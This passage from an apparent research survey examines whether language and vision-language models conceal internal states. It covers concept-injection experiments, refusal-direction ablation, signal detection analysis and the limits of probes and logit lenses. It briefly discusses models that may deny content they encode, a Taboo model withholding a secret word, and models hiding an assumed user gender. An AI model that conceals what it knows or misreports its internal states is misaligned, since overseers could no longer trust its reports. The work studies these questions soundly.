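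The experiments used Lindsey's injection method on Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. Most of them injected 500 concepts at layer 37. Another language model judged whether each reply claimed to detect a thought and whether it named the right concept. Incoherent replies counted as failures to detect.

### Removing the refusal direction

A *refusal direction* is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful requests, which it tends to refuse, and on harmless ones, which it tends to answer. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that models refuse far less often when researchers remove the part of the activations along this direction. Removing part of a computation to see what changes is called *ablation*.

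The table gives the percentage of trials in which Gemma reported an injection, with and without ablation of the refusal direction.

| Version of Gemma-3-27B | Detected an injection | Detected and named the concept | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Refusal direction ablated | 63.8 | 24.1 | 7.3 |

These figures are for injections at half the usual strength, because the ablated model became incoherent at higher strengths. At the usual strength, the original model detected 38.2% of injections.

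The refusal direction came from harmful requests, not from questions about a model's inner states. Since removing it changed the answers about injected thoughts, refusal and denial probably rely partly on the same mechanisms, as the hypothesis predicts. But removing the direction might also make a model more willing to accept whatever a user suggests, and the prompt suggests that an injection is quite likely.

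The rise in correct names seems to count against mere agreeableness but does not rule it out. Gemma named the right concept in 43% of its original detections and about 37% of the additional ones, whereas a model that said "yes" for no reason would have to guess. However, the researchers kept adding the vector while Gemma wrote, so the vector could have supplied the right word even if the "yes" had nothing to do with the injection. In a separate test at full strength, they started the reply with a claim of detection, and Gemma completed it with the right concept 57.7% of the time.

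Ablation also improved detection in Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Macar and colleagues subtracted the false-positive rate from the detection rate, and the largest gain on this measure in each of the five models ranged from 14.6 percentage points in OLMo to 58.2 in Gemma. Removing a random direction of matching size mostly didn't help. But each of these gains is the best of many combinations of layer and strength. Each combination had only ten trials without an injection, so one false positive would change the false-positive rate by 10 points. At the strength used in the table, OLMo's average gain was negligible.

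### Training models to affirm inner states

If learned denial suppresses detection, training a model to affirm inner states should have an effect similar to ablation. Macar and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the same five models on about 1,000 pairs of replies, one in each pair marked as preferred.

In one dataset, the preferred reply affirmed having internal states and the rejected one denied them. In a second, the preferred reply claimed to have something that plays the same role as a human feeling but is not felt in the same way. At the strength used for ablation, the second dataset improved detection in all five models, and the first improved it in all but Ministral-8B. False positives stayed near zero. Gains were largest in Gemma and Qwen2.5-14B and smallest in OLMo.

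The three other datasets, used as controls, contained emotional language, tentative language, and ordinary preference data. Training on emotional language raised detections but also sharply raised false positives, while training on tentative language had no effect. The improvement therefore depended on affirming inner states rather than on sounding emotional or unsure. This is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than ablation alone, because a general increase in agreement should have produced more false positives.

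### A default "No"

To find out how Gemma arrives at its answer, Macar and colleagues used *transcoders*. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they approximate how a layer's feed-forward step, which processes each position separately, transforms its input. For each transcoder feature, the researchers calculated how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No":

a = f · [d·(u_Yes − u_No)]

Here f is the feature's activation, d is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and u_Yes and u_No are the output layer's rows for "Yes" and "No". A negative value means the feature promotes "No". They called the 200 features with the most negative values *gates*.

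The most important gate is in layer 45. In ordinary text, it is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO". In the experiment, it was most active when there was no injection and became less active as the injection grew stronger.

The researchers then reset the gates during injected trials to their levels without an injection, which lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' levels from injected trials into trials without an injection made Gemma report a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Similar changes to the 200 features that most promoted "Yes" had almost no effect, so a simple push towards "yes" is a less likely explanation.

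Earlier features, called *evidence carriers* in the study, suppress the gates. They become more active as the injection grows stronger, and different concepts activate different carriers. Each has a small effect, but resetting about 441,000 of them lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Resetting the carriers for the main gate roughly doubled that gate's activation.

Suppose the gates contribute −3 to the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No", and everything else contributes 2. The total is −1, so the model answers "No". If an injection weakens the gates' contribution to −1.5, the total becomes 0.5 and the answer changes to "Yes". If a weaker injection only changes the contribution to −2.5, the total is −0.5, and the model still denies the injection even though it raised the total by 0.5.

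This is consistent with the main gate being less suppressed for the concepts that Gemma failed to detect. Some of these concepts still influenced the reply. With "mirrors" injected, Gemma said it detected nothing, then mentioned the limits of self-perception. The concept could shape the text, but the evidence of an injection was too weak to overcome the default "No".

Ablating the refusal direction left the main gate's behavior largely unchanged, which complicates the original hypothesis. The default "No" therefore doesn't seem to be the refusal mechanism itself. Macar and colleagues suggest that ablation may let the evidence reach the answer by other routes. The gate is also active before many kinds of "no", so it looks more like part of how Gemma answers questions in general than a mechanism for concealing its internal states.

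### Where accurate reports come from

Gemma's *base model*, the version from before post-training, detects injections no better than the post-trained model, although it should do better if post-training only suppressed accurate reports. The base model reported an injection in 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials at all but the highest strength, and in 42.3% of trials without one. It may simply have continued the dialogue plausibly, since the prompt said that half the trials would involve an injection.

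The open model OLMo-3.1-32B shows when discrimination appears, because its developers released versions from several stages of training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example replies. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), it learns from pairs of replies by minimising

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is a reply's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the starting version, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

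The table gives OLMo's detection rate minus its false-positive rate, in percentage points. The last four rows come from Macar and colleagues' own experiments, which started from the supervised version and used 5,000 preference pairs.

| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| Developers' supervised version | −11.5 |
| Developers' DPO version | +9.8 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
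| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred replies only | −13.5 |

Training a model to prefer one reply over another was therefore enough to make its reports somewhat accurate, but training it to imitate good replies was not. The negative scores don't necessarily mean that a model recognised injections and denied them, because an injection can also make a reply incoherent, and incoherent replies count as failures to detect.

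Refusal training doesn't seem essential. OLMo still scored +11.5 when trained on preference data without the safety examples. With safety examples alone, it scored +3.8, with an uncertainty of 2.7 points. But Gemma's base model scored at most +4.6 after DPO, compared with +38.2 for the developers' finished model, so other parts of post-training must also matter.

Post-training seems to have created most of the model's ability to report injections accurately, while also making the model less likely to use it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that post-training had mixed effects on other judgements too. He compared six base models with their post-trained versions and used linear probes to check what each one encoded. On average, post-training made the models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, even though the probes could tell the texts apart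 well. But it corrected several models' judgements of whether negated statements were true, which those models had encoded but not used.

### Sensitivity or criterion

After ablation, Gemma said "yes" more often both with and without an injection. It may have become better at distinguishing the two, or it may have needed less evidence before saying "yes". Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models, gives the standard formulas:

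d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes trials with an injection from trials without one. A higher criterion, c, means a stronger bias toward answering "no".

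The ablated model has a hit rate H of 0.638 and a false-positive rate F of 0.073, so d′ = z(H) − z(F) ≈ 1.81 and c ≈ 0.55. The original model had no false positives, so its d′ and c are both infinite because z(0) is minus infinity.

A common remedy is to count half a false positive instead of none. With 100 trials without an injection, F would be 0.5% and the original model's d′ would be 1.34, so ablation would seem to have improved sensitivity. With 1,000 such trials, F would be 0.05% and the original model's d′ would be 2.05, so ablation would seem to have reduced sensitivity. The original and ablated models are equally sensitive if the original's false-positive rate was about 0.12%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was lower than that would take roughly 2,500 injection-free trials with no false positives.

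The criterion, by contrast, fell sharply under either assumption, from 1.91 or 2.26 to 0.55. Ablation clearly lowered the model's threshold for reporting an injection, but the published rates don't establish that it made the model better at detecting one. The detection rate minus the false positive rate rose from 10.8 to 56.5 points, but this doesn't show better detection, because a change of criterion alone would have produced almost as large a rise.

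The original rate of zero false reports also depends on the prompt. Macar and colleagues numbered the trials in the prompt from 1 to 10, and found that some higher numbers produced false reports. For example, "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to claim that it detected a thought about apples.

Any rate at its limit causes the same difficulty. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026), models had to remember whether they had produced a pair of words or been given it. The detection rate was fixed near its ceiling, so d′ and c both depended only on false positives and couldn't separate sensitivity from bias.

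A second experiment by Macar and colleagues gives better evidence of increased sensitivity. They used correct answers about 400 concepts to train a single vector, which they added to Gemma's activations in every trial. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives. A change in the criterion alone would have raised a false-positive rate of 0.1% to at least 21%. But the training rewarded accurate detection directly, so the vector may have given Gemma part of the skill rather than revealing what it could already do.

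A graded measure would avoid the problem of zero false positives. Researchers could calculate the AUC of the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits before and after ablation, since AUC doesn't depend on the model's threshold for answering "yes".

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that a graded measure can reveal sensitivity that a yes-or-no answer hides. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance, although probes detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models he calibrated most carefully. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial he could score, but its confidence in that answer distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUC of 0.647.

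Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried steering the image version of Gemma-3-27B towards answering "yes". Using only trials with an injection, they derived a direction from states leading to "no" towards states leading to "yes", and added it at layer 45. The effect depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked about an injection before asking what was in the image, the model had reported no injections without the added direction. With it, the model reported 80% of them and correctly identified 38.7%, with one false positive on 12 neutral images. This suggests that the concept had been available when the model denied the injection.

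When the questions were asked in the opposite order, the same push raised false positives to 83%, and the model claimed to detect thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness". So a denial that disappears under such a push is good evidence that the model was withholding information only if the model still says "no" when no concept has been injected.

### Refusals about images

Training can also make a model say that an image doesn't contain enough information to answer a question. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. A refusal was therefore usually the right response, not a false denial.

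One study fine-tuned three VLMs on 10,000 examples with several methods. A separate experiment left the weights unchanged and added a direction to the activations, computed as the average difference in activations between questions the model had refused and questions it had answered. All the questions were harmless, so this direction is not the refusal direction used on Gemma. The table gives the percentage of questions each model declined and, after supervised fine-tuning, the percentage of replies that both refused and attempted an answer.

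| Model | Original | Direction added | After DPO | After supervised fine-tuning | Mixed replies after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 21.9 | 40.4 | 87.7 | 27.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 31.0 | 31.1 | 90.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 39.9 | 88.7 | 94.9 | 17.7 |

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than the added direction, but the mixed replies show that a model can learn the language of refusal without consistently withholding an answer. Random directions of the same size didn't increase refusals, so the added direction didn't work just by disturbing the activations. Suresh and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the original models use the direction to judge whether an image contains enough evidence.

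Whether the models refused also depended on the prompt. Telling them to decline when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. With the same images and questions, moving this instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in the InternVL models and raised them by 15 in Qwen.

Since every question was unanswerable, these refusal rates can't separate sensitivity from criterion. The researchers checked that the models still described pictures when asked, and none refused. But describing a picture is very different from answering a difficult question about it, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no matched questions that the images could answer.

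A better test would use the same question about an object for pairs of pictures, one that shows the object clearly and one that doesn't. If fine-tuning made a model decline to answer more often only when the object was hidden, it would have improved the model's sensitivity. If the model also began to say that it couldn't tell whether the object was there when it was clearly visible, the training would have produced false denials.

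## What a successful probe shows and what it does not

Most of the evidence that a model encoded content it denied perceiving comes from a probe's accuracy, which can mislead. The probe may fail on exactly the images where the model fails, or it may succeed by detecting something other than the denied content. Even when the probe decodes the denied content from those images, the model may not use that content.

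### Accuracy on the denied images

Suppose a VLM looks at 1,000 street images that all contain a pedestrian, and denies the pedestrian in 50 of them. A probe detects the pedestrian in 95% of the images, so it also errs on 50. If its errors have nothing to do with the model's, it should detect 47 or 48 of the denied pedestrians. If it errs on the same 50 images, it detects none of them, and its overall accuracy is still 95%. With m probe errors and d denials, the probe's accuracy on the denied images could be as low as

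1 − m/d

or zero if m is at least as large as d. A probe with 99% accuracy would err on only 10 images, so it would have to be right about at least 80% of the denials.

The probe's errors probably overlap with the model's, because a small or half-hidden pedestrian is hard for both to detect. For example, Zhang's probes for blurring made about twice as many errors on images where the models ignored the blur. Researchers should therefore separately report a probe's accuracy on images where the model denies perceiving the content.

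*Legible Failures* (2026) probes language models that had to pick the right one of eight obligations. When a model chose wrongly, a linear probe recovered the right obligation 29% of the time in the median model and 65% in the highest-scoring one, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The activations contained some information about the right answer, but in the median model the probe failed on most of the errors.

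All the denied images contain a pedestrian, so a probe that always answered "pedestrian" would score 100% on them. The probe should therefore also be tested on empty streets where the model correctly answered "No". If it answers "pedestrian" for 40 of the 50 denied images and for 3% of the empty ones, it has found a real difference between them. It can't have done so by predicting the model's answer, because that was "No" in both cases.

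When there are more than two possible answers, some may be correct more often than others among the model's errors. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe trained on a model's errors recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected from guessing. But the paper acknowledges that selecting only errors can change how often each answer is correct. If one answer were correct in 60% of the errors, a probe could reach 60% accuracy by always choosing it, so 60% would be a fairer baseline than chance.

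Accurate models also make few errors to study. Qwen2.5-14B answered 97.9% of the questions in *Legible Failures* correctly, which left about 4 errors in a test set of 200, too few for a reliable estimate. Even with 50 denied images, if a probe is right on 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 67% to 89%.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed because it has learned the task rather than because the model encodes the answer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this risk. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

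For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. If "cat" received the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag wherever it appeared. These tags reflect nothing about language, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

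The table gives the results as percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units was almost as good at learning arbitrary ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, because the probe could have memorised most of the tags from the words alone. The linear probe memorised less, but it still reached 71.2% on the arbitrary tags, so even a linear probe can memorise a great deal.

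Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was 26.0 points on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to identify.

A control score thus depends on the activations as well as the probe, which makes selectivity hard to interpret. The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments had pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe only memorises.

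To apply the idea to pedestrians, researchers could give each simulated street a random label and use it for every image of that street. A probe that learned these labels could also have learned which streets usually contain pedestrians. Theodoridis and colleagues largely avoided this problem by testing their pedestrian probes on a town absent from the training images.

Random labels are much less informative if nothing links the training examples to the test examples. Hong and Quan assigned random labels to 1,000 ordinary images and found that probes predicted them no better than chance. They offer this as evidence that probes can't separate just any two sets of images, but their two sets were random halves of the same collection, so there was no difference for a probe to detect. The result shows that the testing procedure was sound, but it provides little evidence of how easily a probe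 could separate two sets that differ in some irrelevant way.

### Confounds and leakage

A *confound* is a property that tends to occur together with the one a probe is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category. Many words nearly always belong to one category, so the probe may predict the category from the word's identity. In street photographs, a probe for pedestrians might instead detect zebra crossings, because pedestrians are often near them, and a probe for counting errors might detect crowded scenes.

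Shen and colleagues address this by reversing the direction of the probe. Their *encoding probe* predicts the activations from a list of known properties. They measure the share of variation it fails to explain, then remove one property and fit the probe again. Suppose the probe leaves 60% of the variation unexplained when the list includes both pedestrians and crossings. If the figure stays at 60% after pedestrians are removed, there is no sign that the activations represent pedestrians separately from crossings. If the figure rises to 63%, they probably do.

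In the models tested, grammar and word identity each explained some variation that the other did not. The method still measures only associations, as the paper acknowledges, and it can control only for properties that researchers think to include.

Breaking the association in the images themselves is simpler, as Theodoridis and colleagues did by rendering each street with and without a pedestrian. Researchers who can't do this can shuffle labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that could have relied on an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. Its control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, so that only position remains informative. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. For pedestrians, the equivalent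 would be to shuffle labels among images taken at the same distance.

*Leakage* occurs when information about the test images influences the probe or the choice of results. Frames from a single drive may look nearly identical, so if some are in the training set and others in the test set, a probe can succeed by memorizing the street. Keeping all images of a given street, drive or person in the same set prevents this.

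*Legible Failures* warns against a less obvious kind of leakage, which is choosing the best layer by its test accuracy. Suppose a model has 36 layers and none of them encodes the pedestrian, so a probe at any layer has a 50% chance of being right about each image. With 50 test images and independent errors, the best layer would score about 65% on average. The real inflation would be smaller because probes at neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on separate images.

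### A label narrower than the claim

A probe can avoid all these errors and still fail to test what it was meant to test. In eight of the nine VLMs that Hong and Quan tested, probes distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99.6% accuracy from the first layer onwards, which suggests that the distinction needs very little processing.

These probes can't show that a model encoded the answer to a question about the image. A street with a pedestrian and a street without one are both labeled "real", so the labels could not have trained the probe to tell them apart. Hong and Quan have therefore dropped an earlier claim that the models preserve the relevant evidence but ignore it.

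They also tested whether the black image affected the model's output. They took statements such as "The image is completely black" and measured how much more likely each became when the image was black:

LAD = max [S(a, black) − S(a, real)]

S(a, ·) is the average log probability per token of statement a, and the maximum is over all the statements. They counted the missing image as registered if this score, which they call latent anomaly detection, was above 1.5. A score of 1.5 means that the tokens of at least one statement became about 4.5 times as likely on average. A second score measured how far the black image shifted the probabilities of the words in the reply.

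Both scores were above their thresholds in 75.9% of 9,000 cases: 28.1% in which the model still invented an answer, and 47.8% in which it refused or said that the image was blank. Hong and Quan had classified the full 75.9% as inventions before they corrected their count of refusals. The correction was largest for Qwen3-VL-32B, where the share of cases classified as inventions fell from 98.9% to 0.9%.

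Two human readers examined 25 invented answers and found no hint in 20 of them that anything was wrong with the image. The output probabilities are therefore better evidence than the probe that the black image had some influence. But, like the probe, they only indicate whether there was an image. To support a claim about a pedestrian the model denies seeing, researchers need to train a probe on images labelled "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" and measure its accuracy on the images where the model made that denial.

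### Removing what a probe finds

Such a probe would show that the pedestrian was encoded, but not that the model used the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing the information and observing what changed. They train a linear probe for a property and remove the direction it relies on from every activation:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

If w = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), then w·h = 4 and w·w = 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (1, −1). The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input. Other directions may carry the same information, so researchers train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always choosing the most common label.

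They applied this to the last layer of BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the words around it. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracies as percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
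| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected the start of a phrase almost as well as parts of speech, but removing information about phrase boundaries did not harm BERT's predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although six are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

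In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for the start of a phrase and 1.5 for the end, slightly more than random removal did. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so their result shows only that the later computation hardly needed them.

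The random control matters most when a property occupies many directions. Removing 738 directions associated with grammatical relations reduced BERT's accuracy to about 7%, but removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12%, so most of the damage came from deleting so much of the activation. Random directions also help as a control when researchers add a vector, although they may not reveal an effect such as the yes-bias in concept injection.

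Removing too little causes the opposite error. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information, since a newly trained probe may still find it elsewhere. A network can also compensate for the loss, so removing a direction may have no effect even if the model used it in the original run. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this compensation with that of the zebra finch, a songbird. Temporarily silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. In language models, later components can partly make up for attention heads that researchers have switched off.

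### Information in one place, influence in another

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both encoded information that had no influence and influential activations that a probe could barely read. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer, the kind of network many VLMs use as an encoder, to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, and it learned to do so perfectly. The network computes its answer from one extra position, the CLS token, which collects information from the image patches.

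They trained linear probes to predict the total count from the activation of a single patch containing a shape, or from the CLS token. They also used activation patching on pairs of images. In one pair, the first image contained shapes A and B and the second contained only A.

In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the total count from patches containing a shape. But when Huang and Chang copied shape A's activation from the two-shape image into the run on the one-shape image, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. A was in the same place in both images, so its activation must have carried information about the rest of the scene. In the final layers, probes on these patches were more than 90% accurate, but copying their activations no longer affected the answer.

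The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes on it were about 90% accurate by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang think attention was still adding information from the image patches in the middle layers, which would have overwritten the copied value.

Part of this result follows from the network's design. The answer depends only on the CLS token, so nothing at the other positions can affect it after the last attention step. The same is true of image positions in the final layer of a VLM's language model.

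The probes in the middle layers may have been weak partly because the dataset was small. With 100 images per count and a quarter of them held out, each probe had only about 750 training examples, while each activation had 768 numbers. The patched activations also seem to have carried only partial information. In one test with three shapes, patching one of them raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with the same network.

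### Which part of a probe affects the answer

A probe's direction can mix information that influences the answer with information that doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two kinds of information in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer each one incorrectly with "True" or "False". At layer 20, an existing truth probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

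They used a sparse autoencoder to express each activation as a combination of features. The probe's score is then approximately

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + … + fₖ(w·dₖ)

where fᵢ is the activity of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, using the size of w·dᵢ. They also ranked them by how much a small change in each would affect the difference between the logits for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would have produced fewer than one.

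Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. The features that ranked highly only for the probe had a much larger effect on the probe's score than on the model's answers.

The title suggests a stronger conclusion than these results support. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed in a further comparison, averaged over five repetitions.

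| What the researchers removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features chosen for their actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 |

The probe's direction did affect the model's answers, but the probe's weights alone were not enough to identify the important features. Alignment (w·d) does not measure whether a feature is active. A feature with w·d = 0.9 contributes nothing if its activity is zero, while one with w·d = 0.2 and an activity of 10 contributes 2. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, 16 features had almost the same effect as the whole direction.

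Removing the features didn't make the model honest either. In a test of 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The gap also narrowed when the researchers chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing features on both lists changed 12.2% of answers, while removing those on the probe's list alone changed 8.5%. The main results come from one layer of one model.

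They also found that equally accurate probes can rely on different features. Logistic regressions trained on the same activations had training accuracies of at least 98% whether or not the researchers penalised large weights. But the probe with the strongest penalty and the probe with no penalty shared only about 4 of their 30 most important features. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to how the model represents truth.

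### Errors in the logit lens and what the tuned lens corrects

Although the logit lens can't learn a task from labelled examples, it can give wrong results for intermediate layers that don't use the output layer's format. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

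The lens is also biased towards some tokens regardless of the input. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the averages from the final layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens typically gave tokens the model often predicts probabilities 16 to 32 times too low. A middle layer may therefore seem to favour "Yes" for every image, so researchers should compare the reading with one from the same question about an image of an empty street.

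The *tuned lens* corrects for these differences by adding a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

probabilities = softmax(W·LN(Ah + b))

Researchers adjust A and b on ordinary text until the lens's probabilities at that layer match the model's final output as closely as possible. Suppose the output layer's row for "Yes" is (1, 0) and its row for "No" is (0, 1), but a middle layer stores the two coordinates in the opposite order, so h = (0, 2) there represents "Yes". Normalisation gives (−1, 1), and the logit lens assigns "No" a probability of 0.88. If A swaps the coordinates and b = 0, the result is (2, 0), which normalises to (1, −1) and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.88.

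The tuned lens greatly reduced the bias, and its predictions were closer to the final output in every model family Belrose and colleagues tested. Removing directions important to the lens's predictions also tended to affect the model. A lens fitted to a base model still worked well on a fine-tuned version, which could help researchers compare a model before and after refusal training.

However, the tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, not what is in the image. It may learn to read "No" from early signs that the model will give that answer and overlook evidence for "Yes". Barez and colleagues note that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps of a computation more often than the logit lens does. A "Yes" from the tuned lens before a final "No" is therefore more informative than its absence.

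The tuned lens is also less useful for images. *LatentLens* (2026) compares the two lenses at image positions in four combinations of language model and vision encoder. The tuned lens gave interpretable readings 1.8 percentage points more often in one combination and less often in the other three. One possible reason is that it is trained to predict the next word, which may have little to do with what an image patch shows.

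The results from both lenses also depend on which tokens researchers count as an answer. As with the driving models' answers, adding up the probabilities of different spellings of "yes" can give a different result from taking the single most probable token. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added the probabilities, while Veikherman and colleagues used the best-ranked spelling.

Judging each answer by its highest-scoring spelling favours the answer with more spellings. If the scores were random and researchers allowed six spellings of "yes" but only two of "no", a "yes" spelling would score highest 75% of the time. They can avoid this by choosing the same number of spellings for each answer in advance and checking whether the result holds under both rules.

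### When a probe finds nothing

A linear probe can miss information that the model uses, because the rest of the network isn't linear. Elazar and colleagues' statement that the model can't be using the information if a probe does no better than chance is therefore too strong for linear probes. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when there is a pedestrian and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when there isn't. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe can't classify all four activations correctly. The next layer could classify them by computing whether the two numbers have the same sign.

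Even among linear probes, the result can depend on the probe's form. When El-Shangiti and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict an object count as a single value on a scale, it performed poorly, especially in later layers. Linear probes that scored each possible count separately succeeded on the same activations. If they had used only the first kind, they might have concluded that the VLMs did not encode the count.

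A probe can also fail because researchers averaged over too many patches, read the wrong position or had too few examples. More flexible probes may help, but they are also better at memorising, so they need a control task. They don't always perform better, either. *Refit the Probe* reports that in some models where a linear probe did poorly, a probe with one hidden layer generally did slightly worse than the linear one.

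A failed probe is stronger evidence of absence if the same probe works in comparable cases. Researchers could match each pedestrian the model denied seeing with one it reported, at the same distance and in similar light. If the probe detected nearly all the reported pedestrians and almost none of the denied ones, the model probably encoded the denied ones more weakly or in a different form. If it missed both groups equally often, the failure would be better evidence that the probe is weak than that the denials are accurate.

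## When encoded content is available to the model

Calling a model dishonest requires evidence that the model itself could have used the content in its report. The table lists types of this evidence from weakest to strongest, using the missed pedestrian as the example.

| Evidence about the pedestrian | Test | What might still explain the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable in the vision encoder | Fit a probe to the encoder's output and score it on the denied images | The information never reached the language model |
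| Decodable in the language model | Fit a probe at the final position and score it on the same images | The answer doesn't depend on what the probe found |
| Changes some output | Remove or replace the content during the run and compare the output probabilities | The effect is too weak, or the model can't put the content into words |
| Reportable under another question | Ask the same model something else about the same image | The other question led the model to extract the content |
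| Poised for report at the moment of denial | Just before the denial, look for the content in a form that drives reports, then check that changing it changes the report | The model left the content out for some reason other than concealment |

Most of the cases so far fall in the middle of the table. When InternVL3.5 got a barrel question wrong, the right answer could usually be decoded from its language model. A dog's fifth leg changed the output, but not enough to correct the count. The models that secretly assumed a user's gender come closest to the strongest grade, because they usually stated the gender when researchers wrote the start of the reply.

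A run that shows one grade of evidence may not show the weaker grades. A Taboo model can give good hints about its secret word, yet the logit lens rarely helped identify the word while the model refused to reveal it. Rewording a question can also change how much evidence a model needs before it says "yes", as the document about introspection did for injected concepts.

### Unseen images and blindsight

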